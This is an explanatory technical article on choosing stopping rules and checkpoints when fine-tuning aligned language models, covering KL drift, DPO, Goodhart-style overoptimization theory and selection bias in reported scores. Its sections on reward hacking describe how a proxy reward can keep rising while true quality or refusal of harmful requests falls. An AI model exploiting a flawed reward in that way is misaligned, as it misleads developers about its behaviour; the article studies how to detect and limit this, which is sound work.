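# Early stopping and drift guards in fine-tuning aligned language models: how stopping rules are chosen and how they change reported results

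## What a stopping rule decides

Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a language model to a task or a manner of answering, after much longer training on general text. At each step, an optimiser slightly adjusts the model's parameters using a small batch of examples. At intervals, the training program saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint. In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) worked with runs of 249 to 756 steps that saved a checkpoint every 25 steps, which left 10 to 31 checkpoints per run. Normally only one of them goes on to testing or to users. A stopping rule determines when training ends or which checkpoint the developer keeps. Early stopping means keeping a checkpoint from before the final one, which the program saves when the planned training budget runs out.

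When to stop matters more if the model is already aligned, meaning that earlier training has taught it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Further training can improve the new skill while weakening the refusals, so the choice of checkpoint determines the reported results for both.

### How the training works

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce written answers. It minimises the loss

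$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t}\log\frac{1}{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x_i,\,y_{i,<t})}$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$, $N$ is the number of examples in the dataset, $x_i$ is the prompt of example $i$, $y_{i,t}$ is token number $t$ of the written answer to it (a token is a word or a piece of one), and $y_{i,<t}$ are the tokens before that one. The loss is low when the model gives high probability to each token of the written answer. While the program computes it, the model always has the correct earlier tokens in front of it. It never has to recover from a mistake of its own, as it must when it writes an answer alone.

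Preference training starts from judgements of which of two answers is better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the older form before they offer a replacement. The developer first fits a reward model, $r_\phi(x,y)$, which gives an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a single score. The fit assumes that a judge prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, so that a lead of one point in score means a 73 percent chance of winning. The parameters $\phi$ minimise the average of minus the logarithm of that probability over the recorded judgements. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to maximise

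$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

In this formula, $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average, $\mathcal{D}$ is a set of prompts, and the answers $y$ come from the model in training. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is usually the model after supervised fine-tuning. The KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much the two models' answers differ, and $\beta$ is the amount of reward needed to offset one unit of divergence.

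The penalty is there because the reward model is an imperfect proxy for human judgment. In the early experiments of Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, 2019), people judged answers written by the starting model. A reward model fitted to such answers becomes unreliable as the new model's answers become less like them. Past some point the reward can keep rising while the answers get worse, which is called overoptimization. The penalty also keeps the answers varied and coherent.

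Direct preference optimization, or DPO, reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. For any reward $r$, the model that maximises the objective above is the reference model reweighted by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and divided by a constant $Z(x)$ that makes the probabilities sum to one. Rafailov and colleagues turn this around and solve for the reward: $r(x,y) = \beta\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big) + \beta\log Z(x)$. The judge's choice depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the awkward constant cancels. What remains is a loss on the language model itself:

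$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad s_\theta(x,y) = \log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Here $s_\theta(x,y)$ is the change in an answer's log-probability from the reference model, and the average is over recorded triples of a prompt $x$, the preferred answer $y_w$ and the rejected answer $y_l$. Training lowers the loss by raising the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones, measured against the reference model. It gives the most weight to pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order.

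Each of these formulas defines an optimum on the training data, but none includes a stopping time. Training for longer brings the model closer to the optimum, whether or not that optimum is desirable.

### Measuring drift in nats

For two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same outcomes, Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the standard definition of KL divergence:

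$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. In preference training $P$ is usually the model in training and $Q$ the reference model.

At one point in an answer, the reference model might give two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, while the trained model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is then $0.9\log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1\log(0.1/0.5)$, which is $0.529 - 0.161$, or about 0.37 nats. The order of the two distributions matters because exchanging them gives 0.51 nats.

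An answer contains many such choices. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), which uses the result to study reinforcement learning, states as a lemma that the divergence between two models' whole answers is the sum, over token positions, of the average divergence at each position, with the earlier tokens drawn from $P$. Twenty choices that all move from 50/50 to 90/10 therefore add up to about 7.4 nats. A typical answer from the trained model then has the favoured token at 18 of those choices and the other token at two, and it is about 1,570 times as probable under the trained model as under the reference. A drift of 7 or 8 nats can thus come from modest changes at about twenty positions or from much larger changes at one or two.

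There are too many possible answers to sum over, so developers estimate drift from samples. They generate answers with the trained model, compute the log-probability of each under both models, and average the difference. This is easy in reinforcement learning, which already generates answers during training. DPO trains on a fixed set of answers, so measuring drift requires generating new ones.

KL figures are easy to confuse because some papers report them per answer and others per token. A KL of 10 nats over a 200-token answer is 0.05 nats per token. KL also doesn't measure whether a change is good or bad. The same 10 nats can come from a politer tone or from answering requests the model used to refuse.

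### Five families of rule

Most stopping rules need examples that were not used in training. Developers divide these into a validation set, for making choices, and a test set, only for reporting the result once every choice is final. *Don't stop me now* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three things that people often conflate: the loss that trains the model, the criterion that ranks checkpoints on the validation set, and the metric by which the developer judges the outcome. These need not agree. If a developer ranks checkpoints on the test set, it becomes a validation set, and the winning checkpoint's score will tend to overstate its performance.

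The simplest rule is a fixed budget. The developer sets the number of steps or passes through the data beforehand and keeps the final model. Ziegler and colleagues trained most of their models for two million episodes, an episode being one prompt with one answer. Lambert notes that reward models commonly get a single pass through the judgements to avoid overfitting. The rule needs no validation data, and Chang and colleagues use the final checkpoint as the baseline that any more sophisticated rule has to beat. Its weakness is that the developer needs some basis for choosing the budget. Acikgoz, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training*, looked back over nine runs of distillation, in which a small model learns to match a larger teacher's probabilities on the small model's own answers. Stopping at step 40 would have given a mean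 accuracy of 33.1 percent, against 29.8 percent at step 260. But they found step 40 by looking at finished runs, and they say this does not validate it for a new pair of models.

A KL budget limits drift by having the developer keep the latest checkpoint whose KL divergence from the reference model stays under a set limit. Acikgoz and colleagues also tried a different kind of KL threshold, which stops training once the divergence from the teacher has fallen to 60 percent of its first value. It scored 32.1 percent, slightly worse than the fixed stop at step 40. This rule is not a drift budget because it tracks the distance to the teacher, which shrinks during training, while drift is the distance from the starting point and usually grows.

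In the classic form of early stopping, the developer keeps the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, which is the training loss computed on held-out examples. For language models, there is fairly strong evidence against relying on this rule. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) covers 11 runs that trained agents, models that carry out tasks over several steps, to imitate a teacher. In 10 of them the loss was lowest after the first pass through the data, but the checkpoint with the best development score always came from the third pass or later. Selecting by loss would have lowered accuracy by 2.1 to 6.7 points. The comparison is slightly biased towards the development score, because the same questions were used to select the best checkpoint and to measure its lead, but the pattern is too regular for luck to explain all of it. The loss averages the logarithms of probabilities,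 so a few held-out answers that have become very improbable can raise it even while the model gets more questions right.

The mismatch can be starker in DPO. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) shows training curves on which a higher evaluation loss goes with a better win rate, and concludes that early stopping cannot fix this because the win rate cannot be monitored during training. That conclusion is too strong. Generating and judging answers is slow and expensive, but a developer can do it for each saved checkpoint, and the same curves mark the point of highest win rate. The loss can also be useful. In another experiment by Acikgoz and colleagues, which used supervised fine-tuning to prepare a model for distillation, the validation loss first levelled off near step 100, and the benefit to distillation stopped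 growing between steps 75 and 150. They treat the plateau only as a place to check, which seems right.

Keeping the checkpoint with the best held-out score avoids the mismatch because it ranks checkpoints on something close to the real goal. Lambert describes the common practice for supervised fine-tuning: teams try several learning rates and select the best checkpoint on a held-out suite of tests. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) computes a score without generating answers. It uses the share of validation pairs on which training has made the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, with two further measures to break ties. The chosen checkpoint also becomes the reference model for the next stage, so drift is measured from a new starting point each time, and a KL limit on each stage would not limit the drift of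 the whole sequence. *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a related rule that takes less compute, scoring a checkpoint from the rewards and probabilities logged over the training steps just before it.

All such scores are noisy. Lambert reports that when the makers of Olmo 3, an open language model, repeated their tests, the scores had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points on GPQA's science questions and 0.25 on the MATH problems. Noise will therefore change a stopping rule's decision more often if the rule uses GPQA scores than if it uses MATH scores.

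Finally, a safety threshold limits how far a property the developer wants to preserve can decline. For example, the developer might keep the latest checkpoint whose refusal rate on harmful requests is no more than five points below the starting model's. A KL budget can partly substitute for this threshold. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) plots safety and helpfulness scores after further fine-tuning, and both fall as the divergence per token from the base model grows. Still, a direct test is safer when the developer can run one, because KL measures how much the model has changed but doesn't identify which behaviors changed.

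### Halting, choosing, penalising, rolling back

A developer can act on the same measurement in quite different ways.

Halting ends the run early, usually when the criterion has failed to improve for a set number of checks in a row, called the "patience". The developer then keeps the best checkpoint so far. This saves computing time, but later checkpoints are never produced. Checkpoint selection lets the run finish and then compares all the checkpoints. Apicella and colleagues compared the two approaches on small networks for tabular data and a larger one for images, and found that no criterion was best in every setting. With checkpoint selection, ranking by the target metric often did as well as ranking by a loss, or better. In several settings it did worse when the same metric also controlled the halt. A likely reason is that accuracy changes in jumps and can stay flat long enough to use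 up the patience. They did not test language models, so the same problem may arise there, but its size is not known from this study.

A drift penalty, such as the $\beta$ term in the objective above, changes the course of training but does not stop the run. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same fixed $\beta$ and different random seeds could finish at quite different values of KL. For some experiments they therefore adjusted $\beta$ during training, raising it when KL was above a target and lowering it when KL was below, by at most 2 percent per update. One experiment had a target of 8 nats. This kind of controller steers the run towards a chosen level of drift, but training still continues until the episode budget is used up.

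Rolling back means returning to an earlier checkpoint after a measure crosses its limit, then resuming training with a changed setting, such as a smaller learning rate or a higher $\beta$. A drift guard is a monitor that halts, slows or reverses training in this way. Anyone with the saved checkpoints can replay a halting rule or a selection rule, but penalties and rollbacks change which checkpoints the run produces, so their effect can't be determined from a finished run.

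### One run and five answers

In an invented example, a developer trains an aligned model on preference data for 600 steps and saves a checkpoint every 100. A checkpoint's win rate is the share of 200 prompts on which a judge prefers its answer to the reference model's. The reference model refuses 98 percent of harmful requests at the start. Validation loss is lowest at step 200.

| Step | KL from reference (nats) | Win rate (%) | Refusal of harmful requests (%) | Rule that keeps this checkpoint |
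|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 54 | 98 | none |
| 200 | 5 | 58 | 97 | lowest validation loss |
| 300 | 9 | 61 | 96 | KL of at most 10 nats |
| 400 | 14 | 60 | 93 | refusal at most 5 points below the start |
| 500 | 20 | 62 | 88 | best win rate |
| 600 | 27 | 59 | 80 | fixed budget |

Five reasonable stopping rules each select a different model. The models' win rates are within 4 points of each other, but their refusal rates range from 80 to 97 percent. If a paper reported only win rates, the choice of rule would seem to do little harm.

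The checkpoint a developer keeps can also depend on when the rule halts the run. Suppose the developer tracks the win rate and stops at the first check without an improvement. The run ends at step 400, where the win rate falls from 61 to 60, and the developer keeps step 300 without seeing the 62 at step 500. With a patience of two checks, the run continues to the end and the developer keeps step 500.

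The win rates, including the 62, are too imprecise to distinguish most of the run's checkpoints. The standard error of a proportion $p$ measured on $n$ prompts is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which is about 3.5 percentage points for these win rates. If each checkpoint had its own 200 prompts, the difference between two of them would have a standard error of about 4.9 points. Even the widest gap in the table, from 54 to 62, is less than twice that. Using the same prompts for every checkpoint usually narrows the error, because hard prompts are then hard for all of them, but hardly enough to rank steps 300, 400 and 500.

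The refusal figures are more reliable. If they too came from 200 requests, the 17-point difference between steps 200 and 600 would be more than five standard errors. The exact step at which the safety threshold is crossed would remain uncertain, because step 400 is right at the 93 percent limit and a second sample of requests could easily give 91 or 95. The developer would need a different set of about 19,000 prompts for each checkpoint to separate win rates of 61 and 62 percent by two standard errors.

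## The theory of when to stop optimising an imperfect reward

A developer can watch the proxy reward rise throughout preference training, but usually can't see the gold reward, which theoretical papers call the true reward, because measuring it takes human judges or costly tests. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) found that a developer can tell when to stop from the proxy's curve if they also know how far the two rewards can differ. Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target.

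### Policies as points in a polytope

The theory covers reinforcement learning in general. An agent in some state takes an action, receives a reward and moves to another state. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each state. For a language model, the state is the prompt and the text so far, and the action is the next token. The occupancy measure of a policy $\pi$ lists how often it takes action $a$ in state $s$:

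$$\eta^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, P(s_t=s,\,a_t=a)$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ gives later steps less weight. The policy's expected reward is $J_R(\pi) = \eta^\pi\cdot R$, the sum of each frequency multiplied by its reward. Each policy corresponds to a point in a space with one axis for every state-action pair, and the expected reward is a linear function of that point.

Policies cannot reach every point in this space. Frequencies can't be negative, and an agent can't leave a state more often than it enters it. These constraints are linear, so with finitely many states and actions the reachable points form a polytope, a flat-sided shape in any number of dimensions. Its corners correspond to policies that always take the same action in a given state. With one prompt and three possible answers, the polytope is a triangle.

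A reward is a vector in the same space, pointing in the direction in which the reward increases fastest. Karwowski and colleagues project this vector onto the dimensions in which policies can differ, and write the result $M_\tau R$. The angle between two projected vectors measures how much the rewards disagree. When the angle is zero, the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

Training by steepest ascent on the proxy begins inside the polytope and moves in a straight line in the proxy's direction. The true reward also rises, as long as the angle between the two rewards' directions is below 90 degrees. Eventually the path meets a face, where some probability has reached zero and can't fall further. The path then follows the face in whichever direction raises the proxy fastest, which may lower the true reward.

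In an invented example, three answers A, B and C have proxy rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0, and true rewards of 0.6, 1.0 and 0. A model that starts with equal probabilities for all three first moves probability from C to both A and B. By the time C reaches zero, the true reward has risen from 0.53 to 0.79. After that, the proxy reward can rise only if probability moves from B to A, so the true reward falls to 0.6 as the proxy reward climbs from 0.95 to 1.0.

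The true reward falls at a face only if the path turns far enough, which is less likely when the two arrows are close together. But the proxy gain per unit of distance never increases along the steepest route, so later steps are riskier.

### The angle at which to stop

Let $\varphi$ be the angle between the next step and the proxy's arrow, and let $\theta$ be the largest possible angle between the proxy and the true reward. In the worst case, the true reward's arrow lies on the far side of the proxy from the step, at an angle of $\varphi+\theta$. If that arrow has length one, the true reward changes by $\cos(\varphi+\theta)$ per unit moved. This is negative once $\varphi+\theta$ exceeds 90 degrees, which is the same as

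$$\cos\varphi < \sin\theta$$

The left side is the proxy gain per unit moved, divided by the length of the proxy's projected arrow. It can be calculated without measuring the true reward. In the example with three answers, $\theta$ is about 29 degrees and $\sin\theta$ is 0.48. The normalised gain drops from 1 to 0.09 when C reaches zero, so the rule would stop optimisation there, with a true reward of 0.79.

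Another invented run takes four steps with $\theta$ at 30 degrees, which puts the threshold at 0.5.

| Step | Proxy gain per unit moved | Angle $\varphi$ | True gain, worst case | True gain, best case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0° | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 37° | 0.39 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 53° | 0.12 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 66° | −0.11 | 0.80 |

Training stops before the fourth step. That step might have lowered the true reward slightly or raised it a good deal, and the proxy curve doesn't show which.

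Theorem 1 of Karwowski and colleagues makes this exact. Suppose that moving from policy $\pi_A$ to policy $\pi_B$ changes the occupancy measure by $\Delta\eta$ and the expected proxy reward by $\Delta J$. Some reward within $\theta$ of the proxy $R_1$ prefers $\pi_A$ to $\pi_B$ if and only if

$$\frac{\Delta J}{\|\Delta\eta\|} < \|M_\tau R_1\|\,\sin\theta$$

The paper allows angles up to 180 degrees, but the argument holds only up to 90. Corollary 1 applies the test to consecutive policies in a run and stops at the first policy $\pi_i$ whose next step satisfies the inequality. The corollary assumes that the optimiser is concave, meaning that the ratio on the left of the inequality decreases from step to step. Without concavity, the rule still prevents a decline but may stop at a poor point.

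According to the corollary, the chosen policy also has the best worst-case reward of any in the run. This is not always true, because the reward that would lose most on the next step may not be the one with the lowest total so far. Suppose $\theta$ is 30 degrees and three steps of length one have gains of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.4. Under the rule, training stops before the third step, but if that step turns in a new direction, it can raise the worst-case total gain from 1.26 to 1.28. This does not affect the guarantee against a decline.

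Implementations should follow the corollary, because the inequality in the paper's pseudocode appears to be reversed. As printed, the loop continues only while the gain is at or below the threshold, so it would normally halt before the first step, which is the safest one.

### What caution costs

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments: grids, a grid with a cliff, random transition tables and trees. For each environment, they drew two random rewards and blended them into a series of ten proxies at increasing distance from the true reward. They optimised each proxy increasingly hard. In 19.3 percent of 30,400 cases, the true reward rose and then fell. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had reported curves of that shape for language models. However, the 19.3 percent figure depends on how Karwowski and colleagues sampled rewards and environments, so it is weak evidence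 of how often language models overoptimise.

With the stopping rule, there was no drop in any case. This confirms the theory, but the test was an easy one because the researchers had created both rewards and could give the rule the exact angle.

Stopping early reduced the true reward by an average of about 10 percent in random environments, 20 percent in trees, 30 percent in ordinary grids and 44 percent in the cliff environment. Individual results ranged from a total loss to a gain of more than 60 percent. In the random environments the median loss was close to 0.1 percent, so a minority of bad cases produced most of the average loss.

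The rule helped when overoptimization was severe. For the cases with a drop, Karwowski and colleagues fitted a line relating the size of the drop to the reward lost by stopping. On that line, the loss reaches zero when the drop is about a fifth of the range between the worst and best policies. The fit is loose, explaining 23 percent of the variation, but it suggests that for smaller drops a developer would usually do better to let the run finish. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the method only where avoiding a decline is essential. A developer who knows only an upper bound on the angle would stop even earlier and could lose more reward.

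### Applying the rule to a language model

Theorem 1 holds for any two policies, so it applies to two checkpoints of a language model regardless of the optimiser that produced them. However, the quantities it requires are hard to obtain.

The angle $\theta$ has to come from outside the run. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it from the amount of data behind the reward model, or from expert judgements of the true reward. If the estimate is too low, the guarantee is lost. For example, if the angle is assumed to be 30 degrees but is really 45, the third step in the table could lower the true reward by 0.14 per unit moved. In the worst case, the damage is as great as with no stopping rule.

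One comment under the Alignment Forum post that introduced the paper, also called *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, questions whether a bound on the angle is a sensible assumption. It argues that proxies fail because they break down completely in new situations, rather than because they are slightly wrong everywhere, and gives the example of a bounty on dead snakes that led people to farm snakes. The objection is partly right. A bound on the angle does allow for severe errors that affect only a few actions, since nearly all of the disagreement can fall on one of them. But the developer would have to know how much disagreement there is in situations that nobody has yet seen, and judgements of ordinary answers can't show that. Another comment says that reinforcement learning on language models is probably very unlike steepest ascent through a polytope. This weakens both the explanation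 of why rewards fall and the 19.3 percent figure, but not Theorem 1.

Occupancy measures are also hard to estimate, because a developer generally has to run the policy many times and still gets noisy frequencies. Estimation is easier when a model gives a single answer to a single prompt. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) shows that drift in occupancy then equals drift in answer probabilities, which the model can compute for any answer it writes.

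Even so, the rule is unusable in its original form. The length $\|M_\tau R_1\|$ adds up the proxy's variation over every possible answer, and almost all possible strings of 200 tokens are gibberish. Any realistic training step changes the probabilities of only a tiny share of these strings. The step's gain per unit moved is therefore very small compared with that length, and for any $\theta$ noticeably above zero the rule would stop training before the first step.

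### Weighting answers by the reference model

Laidlaw and colleagues avoid this problem by weighting each answer by its probability under the reference model. They replace the angle with the correlation $r$ between proxy and true reward on the reference model's answers. A developer can estimate $r$ by having people judge a sample of those answers. They measure distance with the chi-squared divergence, the average of $\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y) - 1$ over answers $y$ from the trained model.

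Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive the exact worst case for a given $r$. Let $G$ be the rise in proxy reward since the start of training, in standard deviations of the reference model's rewards. The true reward, in its own standard deviations, has then risen by at least

$$r\,G - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - G^2}$$

This bound expresses the earlier geometry in different units. Substituting $r=\cos\theta$ and $G=\sqrt{\chi^2}\cos\varphi$ turns it into $\sqrt{\chi^2}\cos(\varphi+\theta)$. It is positive when $G/\sqrt{\chi^2}$ exceeds $\sin\theta$, and the earlier bound of Laidlaw and colleagues changes sign at the same point.

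Karwowski and colleagues test each new step and stop before any possible decline. The correlation bound instead compares the current model with the reference model, so it can allow a decline as long as the result is still better than the start. In the four-step run, if every step has length one and turns the same way, the worst-case total gain falls from 1.38 after three steps to 1.27 after four. The fourth step may therefore make the model worse, but the model is still guaranteed to be better than the reference model.

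For language models, this guarantee soon stops applying. The earlier example of twenty shifted token choices has a KL divergence of 7.4 nats and a chi-squared divergence of about 19,800. Even with a correlation of 0.9, the proxy reward would have to rise by 61 standard deviations before the bound became positive. If the proxy reward is normally distributed on the reference model's answers, the largest possible rise at 7.4 nats is about 3.8 standard deviations. Under the same assumption, a model that follows the optimum of the KL-penalised objective loses the guarantee at about 1.4 nats. Further training may still improve the model, but the theory no longer guarantees it.

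Liu and colleagues say there is no principled way to choose the correlation $r$. For each of five environments, they tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result, and the values they kept ranged from 0.3 to 0.9. For preference training on a language model, they chose 0.4. At that value, $\sin\theta$ is 0.92, and almost every step that does not go straight along the proxy fails the test.

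Agents that act over many steps also bring back the difficulty of estimating occupancy. Liu and colleagues train a separate network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. Their error bound shrinks with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving it takes sixteen times as many. When this network had too little training, policies ended up in situations that the reference policy never visits, where the bound does not apply.

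### KL penalties and other forms of pessimism

A limit on KL divergence is much looser than one on chi-squared divergence when a few rare answers have extreme rewards. Suppose the reference model gives an answer a probability of $e^{-100}$ and a faulty reward model scores it at 10,000. Moving 1 percent of the trained model's probability to that answer raises the average proxy reward by 100. The KL divergence would be only 0.94 nats, while the chi-squared divergence would be around $10^{39}$.

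*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) describes how a heavy-tailed proxy reward, one whose extreme values are not rare enough, can grow without limit under a small KL budget. Kwa and colleagues named this problem catastrophic Goodhart in 2024. The 2026 paper proposes penalising Rényi divergence, a family of measures that includes a close relative of chi-squared. For rewards with moderately heavy tails, a fixed budget then limits how far the proxy can inflate, but this limit doesn't show that the true reward rises. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), earlier results found that the outcome depends on whether the proxy's error has heavier tails than the goal.

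The practical difference between KL and chi-squared penalties may be smaller than the theory suggests. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a language model on a small reward model and used a larger one as the true reward. The reference model scored 16.37 on the true reward, and training without a penalty lowered this to 9.16. The best KL penalty gave 16.81 and the best chi-squared penalty 16.94, a gap within the variation between random seeds. They used the true reward to choose the strength of both penalties, which a developer normally could not do.

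Limiting drift from the reference model doesn't correct the reward. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls KL control a last-resort hedge, since training still maximises the same faulty proxy within a smaller region. The same applies to early stopping. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) gives a related result for a learner whose family of models can't represent the problem exactly. The bound on its cumulative regret includes a term that grows in proportion to the number of episodes, so the guarantee per episode can't improve past a certain level. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits the reward into a true part and a spurious part, and constructs a two-outcome example in which preference training lowers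 the true acceptance rate although the reward looked predictive beforehand. If the spurious part determines the direction of training from the first step, no stopping point improves on the reference model.

Pessimism can also enter through the training data, without an estimate of $\theta$ or $r$. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* trains several DPO models on separate parts of the preference data and scores each answer by the lowest probability that any of them gives it, after an adjustment that puts the models on a common scale. An answer that only one model favours, perhaps because of a few odd judgements, therefore becomes unlikely. For finite sets of prompts and answers, the guarantee requires the data to cover one good policy well, whereas for ordinary DPO the data must cover every policy the training might reach.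 Generating an answer takes longer when the models disagree. The guarantee also assumes that the judgements follow the true reward apart from random error. If the judges consistently prefer longer answers, every model will learn that preference, and taking the lowest probability won't remove it.

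## Why the best-scoring checkpoint looks better than it is

A held-out test contains only a sample of the questions users might ask, so each checkpoint's score is an estimate. Some checkpoints happen to suit the sample, and the one with the highest score is likely to be among them. Its score therefore tends to overstate how well it will do on new questions, even if the test measures the right thing.

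*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the problem in decision analysis, where a manager picks the project with the highest estimated value. Its simplest example (quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum's article *Optimizer's curse*) has three options that are all worth exactly zero. Each estimate is correct on average and has a standard error of one. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so the manager should expect the chosen project to be worth 0.85 less than estimated.

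### The size of the bias

Checkpoint $i$ has true accuracy $q_i$ and measured accuracy $S_i = q_i + e_i$, where the error $e_i$ averages zero over possible samples of questions. If all $k$ checkpoints have the same true accuracy $q$, the expected top score is $q + \mathbb{E}[\max_i e_i]$, and the second term is positive whenever the errors differ.

Checkpoints from one run answer the same questions, so their errors are correlated. With a standard error of $\sigma$ and a correlation of $\rho$ between any two checkpoints, each error splits into a shared part and a private part:

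$$e_i = \sigma\big(\sqrt{\rho}\,c + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,u_i\big)$$

Here $c$ and all the $u_i$ are independent standard normal variables. The shared part moves every score equally, so it has no effect on which checkpoint wins and averages out to zero. Only the private part causes bias:

$$\text{bias} = \sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}\;m_k$$

where $m_k$ is the expected maximum of $k$ independent standard normal variables. It is 0.85 for three, 1.54 for ten and 2.04 for thirty.

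On a test of 500 questions, a checkpoint with 60 percent accuracy has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.6\times0.4/500}$, or 2.2 points. If the errors of different checkpoints have a correlation of 0.8, the part of the error that they don't share has a standard deviation of 0.98 points. The best score among 10 such checkpoints is then 1.5 points too high on average, and the best among 30 is 2.0 points too high.

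| Equally good checkpoints | Bias, no correlation (points) | Bias, correlation 0.8 | Bias, correlation 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 3.4 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 30 | 4.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 1.2 |

Going from 10 to 100 candidates adds only a point to the bias at a correlation of 0.8. In finished runs, Chang and colleagues measured an average bias of 1.29 points, close to the calculated value for ten candidates. The lowest score is too low for the same reason, so ten equally good checkpoints would typically show a gap of 3 points between the best and worst scores.

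The bias is smaller when the checkpoints truly differ in quality, because luck then has less influence on the ranking. In a 2007 correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler replaced the numbers in one simulation but kept this finding. For two checkpoints in the example above, the bias is 0.55 points if they are equally good, 0.20 if one is truly 2 points better, and less than 0.01 if it is 4 points better.

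Choosing the checkpoint with the highest score can still be sensible. Suppose the true accuracies of ten checkpoints vary with a standard deviation of one point. The highest-scoring checkpoint will then appear about 2.2 points better than the average one, and about half of that lead, 1.1 points, will be real.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, analyse the same effect on public leaderboards. They show that when models are truly tied, the bias is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of test items, whatever the correlations between models. Reducing the bias to half a point for ten checkpoints with a correlation of 0.8 would therefore take about 4,500 questions. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks, Xu and colleagues estimate that the two leaders' score of 79.2 percent is 0.9 points too high. Seven of the 13 increases in the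 top score during 2025 were smaller than 0.9 points.

### Thirty tries against one

The bias does the most harm when one side of a comparison has more candidates than the other. Suppose a researcher trains a model with a new method, scores 30 checkpoints on the test and reports the best, but reports only the final checkpoint for the baseline. If the two methods are equally good, the new one will still appear 2.0 points better on average. If the correlation between all the models' errors is 0.8, a researcher using a standard paired test at the 5 percent level would find the new method significantly better about one time in four, when the rate should be one in forty.

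In *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, Cawley and Talbot (2010) produced a false winner of this kind with small classifiers. They compared three methods on 13 datasets, choosing each method's settings afresh for every split of the data into training and test examples. The average ranks were 1.92, 2.00 and 2.08, practically a tie. They then evaluated one of the methods with a shortcut common at the time, choosing its settings on the first five splits and using the median values for the remaining splits. Its average rank improved to 1.23, against 2.38 for each of the other two, and it was significantly better by the usual statistical test.

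Part of the advantage arose because some examples used to choose the settings later appeared in test sets. However, the shortcut also lowered the error in a simulation without this overlap. The median of five choices is less noisy than a single choice, so the reported figure came from a more reliable procedure than a user with one dataset could follow.

Treating every method the same way helps, but it doesn't always make the comparison fair. When Cawley and Talbot applied the shortcut to all the methods, it lowered one method's error on a heart disease dataset by 1.01 points and another's by only 0.27. In a further experiment, the shortcut hid the poor performance of a method whose settings they chose with a very noisy criterion. Picking the best checkpoint can likewise favor the method with the less stable training run. If the errors of one method's checkpoints correlate at 0.6 and those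 of a more stable method's at 0.8, the best of ten will look 2.1 points too good for the first method and 1.5 for the second.

### When selection makes the model worse

Cawley and Talbot show that selection can harm the model as well as inflate its score if the search is flexible enough. On a simulated task, they fitted a classifier to 1,000 separate samples of 64 examples, adjusting its settings step by step to reduce the cross-validation error. This is the average error when each portion of the data is held out in turn. The cross-validation error fell throughout the search, but the true error, which they could compute because they had generated the data themselves, began to rise after 30 to 40 steps.

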